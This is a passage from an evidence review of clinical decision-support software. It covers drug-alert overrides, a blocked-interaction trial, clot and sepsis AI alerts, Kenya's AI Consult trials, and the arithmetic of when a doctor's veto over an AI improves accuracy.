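In 2013, a teenager with a bowel disease in hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was due to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra one evening. A wrong entry turned this into an order for 38½ tablets, and he took them all. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the doctors, pharmacists and nurses all carried out the order because the electronic record gave that dose. One of the people who could have stopped it was a pharmacist who had to approve every drug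 order for the children's wards, according to an account by Robert Wachter, a senior UCSF doctor, quoted on the blog Isegoria.

The nurse scanned the barcode, and the system confirmed the number of pills. In GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Wachter says the nurse remembered thinking "what a good kid he is" for taking them all. About six hours later, after the boy had become anxious, confused and numb, a junior doctor noticed the dose. The boy survived, though the city's poison control centre had never heard of an accidental overdose that large.

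KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the hospital's investigation named alert fatigue among the causes. GBH also lists pop-up alerts as a contributing factor. But the staff also trusted the computer too much, relying on a wrong order and on a barcode check that repeated the mistake. The scan could confirm that the nurse was following the order, but it could not catch an error in the order itself. Wachter told UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that the digital system had acted "partly as the perpetrator", though he also thinks patients are far safer with computers than without.

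Hospitals can make doses several times above the published maximum impossible to select, but UCSF had decided against it, according to another passage from Wachter reproduced on the blog Slackfeed (2015). Such a limit would very likely have prevented the overdose.

### A block on one dangerous combination

A randomised trial involving the same antibiotic shows how blocking a drug combination can go wrong. Patients who take the antibiotic with warfarin, a blood thinner, are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Brian Strom, who led the trial at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine that this is one of the "very, very few" drug interactions shown to matter, so it seems a good candidate for a block.

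Strom and colleagues assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In one, a pop-up blocked the order for the second drug. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the prescriber could get around the block by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the other group, a pharmacist continued to call the prescriber about the combination, as before the study.

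The block greatly changed prescribers' behaviour. After 57.2% of its 194 alerts, the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts in the other group. But the block also delayed drugs that four patients needed, warfarin for two and the antibiotic for two. IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm, but the trial ended early because of the delays. The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

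The main measure counted a prescriber who gave up on a drug the patient needed as a success, just like one who avoided a dangerous combination. It's unclear whether the block did more harm than good. If prescribers had changed orders after those 194 alerts only as often as the other group did, they would have done so about 26 times instead of 111. So the block changed roughly 85 more orders, but also caused four known delays. If even one in 20 of those 85 orders would otherwise have led to a harm as bad as a delay, the block would have prevented about as much harm as it caused. The trial was too small to measure how many bleeds the block prevented.

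Much of the apparent contradiction between the two cases comes from how often each order is justified. Almost nobody needs 39 times the normal dose of an antibiotic, so software that blocks it will rarely be wrong. Some patients do need warfarin and Septra together. About 300 a year still received both at the Pennsylvania hospitals after the trial, when pharmacists were again phoning prescribers about the combination. To justify blocking an order, a hospital therefore has to know how often there is a good reason for it, as well as how severe the harm could be.

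### Improving the alerts

Drug interaction alerts can change prescriptions, but it is hard to show that they help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but did not significantly reduce the drug injuries they were meant to prevent. The estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds of injury, with a margin of error from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

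Other reviews are more favourable, partly because they cover more than drug interactions. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government evidence review, concluded with moderate confidence that electronic ordering combined with decision support reduces medication errors. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found better prescribing in 84% of them. However, interaction alerts helped in only five of ten studies, and most of the 69 studies were of poor quality. Together, these reviews give good reason to improve alerts rather than abandon them.

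Poly and colleagues suggest first removing the types of alert that doctors nearly always override for good reason, such as allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already tolerated. Correcting the records behind the alerts should help too, since doctors often cite an outdated allergy or medication list as their reason for overriding. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that clinicians used decision support more in trials where somebody had formally checked the patient data it relied on.

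However, a hospital shouldn't expect the override rate to fall much. Felisberto and colleagues found that it stayed high even after changes that greatly reduced the number of alerts. In the worked example, halving the false alerts from 990 to 495 without losing any true ones would spare doctors many interruptions, but a perfect doctor would still override 85% of the remaining alerts. Cutting alerts can also remove true ones. Reviewers disapproved of 2% to 18% of duplicate-drug overrides, for example, so turning off that category would remove some warnings that doctors should have heeded. Showing duplicate-drug alerts in the margin of the screen, without interrupting the doctor, is a safer first step.

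Hospitals can rank the remaining alerts by severity, so that only the most dangerous drug combinations interrupt the doctor and minor ones appear less intrusively. Some hospitals have reported higher acceptance after doing this, but Hussain and colleagues compared designs across studies and saw no clear advantage for ranked pop-ups or for pop-ups that required a reason. A severity label is useful only if it reflects the risk to the particular patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study in which doctors overrode 87.3% of alerts in the highest category. More than half of all the alerts in that study were for ondansetron, a common anti-nausea drug, given with another drug that can affect heart rhythm. If the top category fills up with routine combinations, doctors will learn to ignore it as well.

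**Hospitals should block very few orders.** Poly and colleagues recommend blocks for harmful drug interactions and for kidney alerts. That seems too broad, given what happened in Philadelphia when a hospital blocked an unusually well-chosen interaction. Extreme doses are better candidates. Even for those, the hospital needs a quick way to make exceptions and someone to check for delayed treatment, because a log of cancelled orders won't show which patients needed the drug.

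A milder option is to make the doctor speak to a pharmacist first. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors could prescribe certain forbidden drug pairs only with a password, changed daily, from a pharmacist who explained the danger. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. They may sometimes have been wrong, but they weren't clicking absent-mindedly, so fatigue can't fully explain high override rates elsewhere.

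**Some alerts should go to pharmacists.** Hussain and colleagues compared 15 pop-up systems with seven alternatives, four of which sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice from pop-ups and 61.6% from the alternatives. A pharmacist can discard irrelevant warnings and phrase the relevant ones more tactfully. However, the systems were in different hospitals and handled different kinds of alert, and the pharmacist systems mostly covered topics such as antibiotics and kidney dosing, which doctors often ask pharmacists about anyway.

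Pharmacists can get alert fatigue too. A pharmacist did not stop the overdose in San Francisco, and in Philadelphia the prescribers who were due a call from a pharmacist rarely dropped the order within ten minutes, although some may have changed it later. If a hospital redirected its alerts to pharmacists before removing the useless ones, the pharmacists would have to sort through the same 990 false alarms for every 90 real dangers.

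## What happened when clinicians overruled AI in use

Prescribers dismiss most drug alerts, but radiologists accept most of what a clot detector flags. In the lung-clot study described earlier, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. The hospitals switched the software on at different times from August 2019, and the AI's output is available for 53,880 scans. Out of every 10,000 of these, the results were:

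| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist saw no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 892 | 174 |
| AI flagged nothing | 157 | 8,777 |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The table suggests that this gap arises because the AI gave more than eight times as many negative results as positive ones. Radiologists disagreed with similar numbers of each, so the disagreements made up a much smaller share of the negative results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead take the gap to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily.

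Radiologists may have rejected some flags without examining them. The typical radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image in only about a third of alerts. The radiologists who did this least (for 8% of alerts) and those who did it most (45%) both rejected about 19% of flags, while a group in between rejected only 9%. Those who looked least may have been ignoring the software and those who looked most may have been finding its mistakes, but an override rate alone can't distinguish the two.

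### Fewer rejected flags over time

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate stayed roughly level after that. Radiologists may have learned from experience, for example by hearing that a patient whose flag they had rejected did have a clot. Automation bias is another possible explanation, especially because the average number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled after the software arrived. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of being blamed for a missed clot could make radiologists more likely to accept a flag, whether or not it is right.

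Out of 100 flags, radiologists came to accept 18 that they would once have rejected. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the 18 were real clots. At Northwell, specialists sided with the radiologist on about 86% of disputed flags. If the same was true of the first-year rejections here, about 26 of the 30 rejected flags were false. When radiologists later rejected only 12, they would have accepted at least 14 false flags, and those patients would have taken blood thinners unnecessarily.

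The overall diagnosis rate is evidence against this. If radiologists had accepted 18 more flags per 100 and changed nothing else, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot would have risen by almost two percentage points, but it rose only from 10.1% before the software arrived to 10.3% afterwards. Something else probably changed. The software may have raised fewer false flags in later years, or the mix of patients may have changed, since the emergency department's share of scans rose from 56% to 75%. Specialists could settle the question by reviewing a random sample of accepted and rejected flags from each year, but the study includes no such review.

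Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's flags and others almost none. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate was about 65% at the start, 30% by year two and 50% by year five. But the typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and so saw roughly seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting a flag, about one in 24 would still reject three or more out of seven. A hospital should therefore be slow to treat a radiologist as an outlier based on one year's flags.

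### Deaths and repeat scans

After the software arrived, deaths within a year barely changed (11.7% before, 11.8% after), but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would easily explain. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as "roughly unchanged", which is true only of the one-year figure. The Covid pandemic and the growing share of emergency patients could account for the rise in 30-day deaths. The comparison therefore can't show whether the software did any harm, and it is even weaker evidence about the effect of overriding it.

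Repeat scans give some evidence of who was right the first time. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans, but the original clot may have dissolved under treatment. When only the AI had flagged a clot, both found one on 31% of the repeat scans, but some of those clots could have formed between scans.

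About 93% of patients with a disagreement had no second scan. The published percentages imply that only about 48 patients had one after only the radiologist made a diagnosis, and about 26 after only the AI flagged the first scan. These patients are too few to show which side was usually right, and they are also unrepresentative, because doctors tend to repeat a scan when someone is still ill or the first result left them unsure.

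### Better advice without better outcomes

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is stronger evidence about patient outcomes because clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues studied 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

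Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

The adjustment is reasonable because one clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with the tool but only 9% of those without it. If failures were more common at such clinics, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Still, the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it deserves some caution.

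The trial showed no clear benefit, even though the expert panel approved of about 92% of the red alerts. This is partly because the trial was small for such a rare outcome. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

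Clinicians also left much of the advice unused, fully following only 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed. The panel considered just 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified. Even if the other 716 included all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, the remaining 521 were partial or complete overrides. The panel therefore considered at least 521 of the 805 overrides (65%) unjustified. But it judged from the records, and a clinician who had examined the child may have had a good reason that she didn't write down.

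Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The panel was more likely to approve the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. However, the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, and several of the treatment decisions the researchers checked hardly changed. Among feverish patients, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Among people newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment with the tool and 24% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Some prescribing did change. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the language model cost.

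An improvement in care might not show up within 14 days. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, and many had infections that would have cleared up anyway. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes, but that benefit appears only years later. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so they may have had less room to improve than clinicians elsewhere.

Finally, some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool before. The trial began four days after an earlier study at the same clinics ended. In that study, clinicians seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. If clinicians kept their new habits, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

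Treatment failures were rare enough to explain why the result wasn't statistically significant. But treatment changed only slightly, which is a reason to doubt that a larger trial would find a large benefit unless clinicians acted on more of the advice.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Penda had already shown that it could get clinicians to act on more of the advice. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Like the later trial, the study assigned clinicians at random, giving AI Consult to half of those at each clinic. The software ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have received.

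At first, showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which Penda calls "left in red". Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

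Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes. Outside doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of visits. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. In the next seven weeks, treatment errors were 13% less common and diagnostic errors 16% less common. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also improved the software's instructions during the first month. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

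Patients still didn't clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could also be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered these questions. Both Kenyan studies are therefore compatible with a small benefit but don't establish one.

Counting visits left in red helps find ignored alerts, but hospitals should be careful about ranking clinicians by that count. The outside doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the software's final treatment rating was red, compared with 34% where it was green, so the alerts were informative. But in about a third of the red cases, the doctors saw no serious treatment error, so the clinician may have been right to leave the alert unresolved. One clinician complained that the software flagged injections even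 when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Under Penda's ranking, a clinician who correctly ignored that alert would look worse than a colleague who followed it.

Ignoring a correct alert can do much more harm. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It was early in the first month, when alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where the software logged red alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. The infant's case also shows why hospitals need to record whether an alert appeared on the screen, since otherwise they can't distinguish a display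 fault from an override.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill quickly, so hospitals use software to look for early signs in patients' records. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, one such system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals and had a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and 38% of the evaluated alerts were confirmed as sepsis.

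Clinicians kept responding to TREWS even though most of its alerts weren't confirmed. One likely reason is that the alerts were fairly rare, at about one for every 15 hospital visits. TREWS's 38% confirmation rate was also far higher than the 8% in the drug-alert example above.

Patients with sepsis seemed to do better when clinicians acted quickly on an AI alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study by Adams and colleagues in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger difference, 4.5 points, among patients whom the system had also marked as high risk. It also reports that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells such alerts.

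This doesn't show that overriding TREWS kills patients, because the comparison group included more than deliberate overrides. According to the American Medical Association, it included patients whose alerts clinicians had dismissed, confirmed after more than three hours, or never addressed. Doctors also tend to confirm an alert quickly when the signs are obvious, while patients with confusing symptoms may be harder to both diagnose and treat. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but they couldn't adjust for everything the doctor saw at the bedside.

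The comparison also covers only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out every case in which a doctor correctly dismissed a false alert, and any harm from unnecessary treatment. A hospital would need to count patients without sepsis too in order to judge a rule about overrides.

Other sepsis software has performed much worse. When outside researchers tested a widely used model from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, they found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the same review. Epic says that studies in hospitals have found better outcomes with its model and that a newer version performs better. But if a hospital's software is as inaccurate as that test suggests, a nurse who doubts an alert will usually be right, and the lack of an alert is not good evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

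Sepsis alerts probably help on average. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Since about 14% of the patients died, that would mean two or three fewer deaths per 100 patients. But hospitals often introduce alerts together with training and new treatment protocols, so the software may not account for the whole reduction.

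There is less evidence about how alerts based on machine learning affect patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, but only three measured what happened in real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. That is a worthwhile gain in speed, but it doesn't show what would happen if staff couldn't override the alert.

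### Nurses who felt unable to override an alert

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in Nevada in which a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused.

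A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports instead that the doctor stepped in and the woman received fluids slowly. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

The alert may well have been right, since very low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment. The hospital's protocol required a large dose of fluid after a warning of possible sepsis, with no exception for a patient whose kidneys couldn't cope with it, and more accurate software wouldn't have solved that problem.

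In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, describes a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong because it didn't account for her patient's leukaemia. She said the rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she wrongly overrode the alert. She drew the patient's blood, and the test was negative.

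UC Davis disputes this account of its rules. It says it recommends the protocol but doesn't require it, and that it doesn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts may be honest, because a hospital can formally allow nurses to override an algorithm while its managers or the wording on the screen lead them to believe they can't.

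Beebe was apparently right about the patient, but the blood test may still have been the right decision. If 12% of alerts are correct, as in the test of Epic's model, a blood test is worthwhile when missing sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as testing unnecessarily. A nurse's doubts should lower the probability of sepsis. Even at 3%, the test is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 32 times as bad, and for a leukaemia patient it probably is. A 3% chance of sepsis wouldn't justify giving a dialysis patient a large dose of fluid. A hospital could reasonably expect a blood test after most alerts and still let nurses withhold fluids until a doctor has seen the patient.

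It's hard to know how common such conflicts are. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, cited by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed weren't in patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they were allowed to override the system, 31% (roughly 80 nurses) said they weren't, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. The survey suggests that some nurses believe they can't override the software, but it's weaker evidence of how many hospitals have such a rule.

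Drawing on focus groups with nurses, the report *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) argues that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors.

Requiring nurses to check every alert is less dangerous than requiring them to treat every alert, but it still takes up their time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false and that staff must evaluate each one. The share of correct alerts is still well above Epic's 12%, but Mitchell says the checks take nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to the care team.

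Nurses sometimes notice a problem before the software does. UC Davis tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, and dropped it after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. According to Beebe, nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did.

Some nurses may defer to AI too readily. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told The Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Clinicians interviewed for the same article, which Becker's Hospital Review summarises, warned that punishing nurses for overriding the software would make them rely on it more.

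Software can also use a nurse's concern as evidence. Researchers at Columbia University built a system called Concern, which estimates a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on the patient and from notes such as "seems off". In initial results, it warned of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. It would probably become less accurate if nurses learned to wait for an alert before taking a closer look.

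## Whether an expert's veto improves on the AI alone

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. An expert checks its answers and can reverse any of them. If she corrects 40 of the errors but also reverses 50 correct answers, 110 patients end up with a wrong answer, 10 more than if the AI had decided alone. If she corrects the same 40 errors but reverses only 20 correct answers, her veto reduces the number of wrong answers from 100 to 80.

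Call the AI's error rate *e*. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of its errors that the expert corrects, and the wrongful-reversal rate, *r*, is the share of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. The veto removes *c* × *e* errors per case and adds *r* × (1 − *e*), so it helps only if

*r* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

As the AI improves, the expert can afford fewer wrongful reversals. For an expert who always catches 40% of the errors, the limits are:

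| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she catches | Wrongful-reversal rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04% |

On a yes-or-no question, an expert's veto improves on the AI alone when more than half of the expert's overrides are right. That was true of the radiologists who contradicted the fracture software, who were right 88% of the time, but not of the clinicians in the ear study, who were right in about a third of their overrides.

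In the skin cancer data, the AI was wrong in 296 of the 1,508 readings, or 19.6%. Doctors who saw its answer ended up right in 101 of those 296, a catch rate of 34%. Their veto would have reduced errors if they had reversed fewer than 8.3% of the AI's correct answers, but they reversed 18%. With the final say, the doctors made 413 errors, compared with 296 if everyone had used the AI's answer.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors an expert catches are five times as harmful as the ones she introduces, she can make five times as many wrongful reversals before her veto does more harm than good, or about 4% instead of 0.8% when the AI's error rate is 2%. If the errors she introduces are the more harmful ones, her veto can do more harm than good even when it reduces the number of errors. At Northwell, dismissing every clot that only the AI had flagged would avoid about six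 false diagnoses for each real clot missed, which is worthwhile only if missing a clot is less than about six times as bad as a false diagnosis.

### The argument for removing the veto

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, that doctors who supervise AI will soon make care worse. They say that language models already match or outperform doctors at getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that when AI is consistently better than people at a task, it does better alone than with a person correcting it. They expect doctors to fall further behind as AI improves and doctors lose skills. According to Axios'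 *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, they predict that AI will be ready to work alone in at least some clinical workflows by 2030.

Two of the four have commercial interests in the outcome. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, as Southwick (2026) notes in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an article based on an interview with Emanuel. These interests could affect which studies the two find persuasive, but they don't affect the arithmetic.

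Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. The last row of the table supports him if doctors still override the AI fairly often. To improve on the AI, a doctor who catches 40% of its errors would have to wrongly reverse fewer than one in 2,500 of its correct answers. But the 99.9% is hypothetical, and the AI systems in the experiments below performed much worse.

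The American Medical Association disagrees with the article. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many patients probably wouldn't. But a patient who wants to be treated by a doctor may not want that doctor to overrule a more accurate diagnosis, so Whyte's question doesn't settle who should have the final say on the diagnosis.

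The AMA has a better argument in a framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society. According to Southwick, the framework makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and for fitting decisions to each patient's preferences and goals. The break-even rule can't settle disagreements about these matters because neither side has made a countable error, as in the earlier blood thinner example.

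*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports a similar view from two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions even where AI is better at diagnosis. Both know the evidence for AI, having helped to run trials, described below, in which a language model outscored doctors.

### When people make AI's answers worse

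There is good evidence that, on average, people worsen the performance of an AI that is better than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

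The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), but when the person was better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = +0.46).

In one of the experiments, an AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. When people had the final say and could consult the AI's answers, they were right about 69% of the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust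 the AI.

Their newer analysis, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find studies and extract results, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. By late October 2026 it included 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Without eight outliers, it shrinks to −0.20.

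Both analyses may slightly exaggerate the loss, because their baseline is whichever performer scored better, and the winner has often had some luck. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or people recruited online, doing tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. A hospital can conclude that a veto over a better AI often does harm, but it can't assume that its own doctors would do as badly as these participants.

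### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists that shows how good advice can fail to help. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and at other times they also saw the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. The main results cover two broad types of abnormality. The reference standard was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

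The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they failed to combine it well with the AI's estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both estimates came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and allows for it in her estimate. If the AI then gives a 30% chance of disease because of the same shadow, and she treats that as a second sign of disease, she counts the shadow twice. Consistent with this, radiologists who saw an AI estimate between 20% and 60% raised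 their own estimates on average, when they should have lowered them.

As a result, the AI's advice helped radiologists when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and made them do worse when it was unsure. But in the confident cases, the AI alone did better than a radiologist who had seen its estimate. In the uncertain cases, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without its advice.

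Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, counting $10 for a radiologist's time. For one of the two abnormalities, if a missed diagnosis was costly enough, the best policy sent about half of the cases to a radiologist, mostly without the AI's estimate, and left the rest to the AI alone. Few cases went to a radiologist with the AI's advice, which is the usual arrangement in hospitals.

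This is strong evidence against giving radiologists a veto over everything the AI does, but the best division of cases might be different with another system. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and processed only the X-ray, while a newer one might also use the clinical history. The radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and might have learned to use it better over months of work. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have sent them many more cases with the AI's advice.

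In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that this comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

### Language models and written cases

The best-known result with language models looks even worse for doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, and the others had only their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while the median score was 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for those who couldn't. The difference between the two groups of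 physicians could easily be due to chance.

The trial doesn't show that the physicians rejected excellent answers. GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds, while the physicians had to write their own. More than half of them had used the chatbot less than once a month, if at all. Some may never have seen the answers that scored so well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, notes that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations, including that physicians dismissed correct suggestions. A fairer test of a veto would show every physician GPT-4's full answer and count what they changed.

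A companion trial found no sign that physicians made the answers worse. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patients, with questions about tests, treatment and patients' circumstances. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. A low score doesn't mean poor care, because the marking scheme gave points for every reasonable answer, and no one would list them all. The comparison between physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone is too imprecise to rule out that adding a physician lowered the score by nine points or raised it by seven.

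The scoring may also have inflated the results of GPT-4 and the physicians who used it. It did not deduct points for wrong answers, so longer answers could score higher, and language models tend to write more than people do. A physician who struck out a dangerous suggestion would have gained no points for it, so the trial is a poor test of a veto, whose main purpose is to remove such suggestions.

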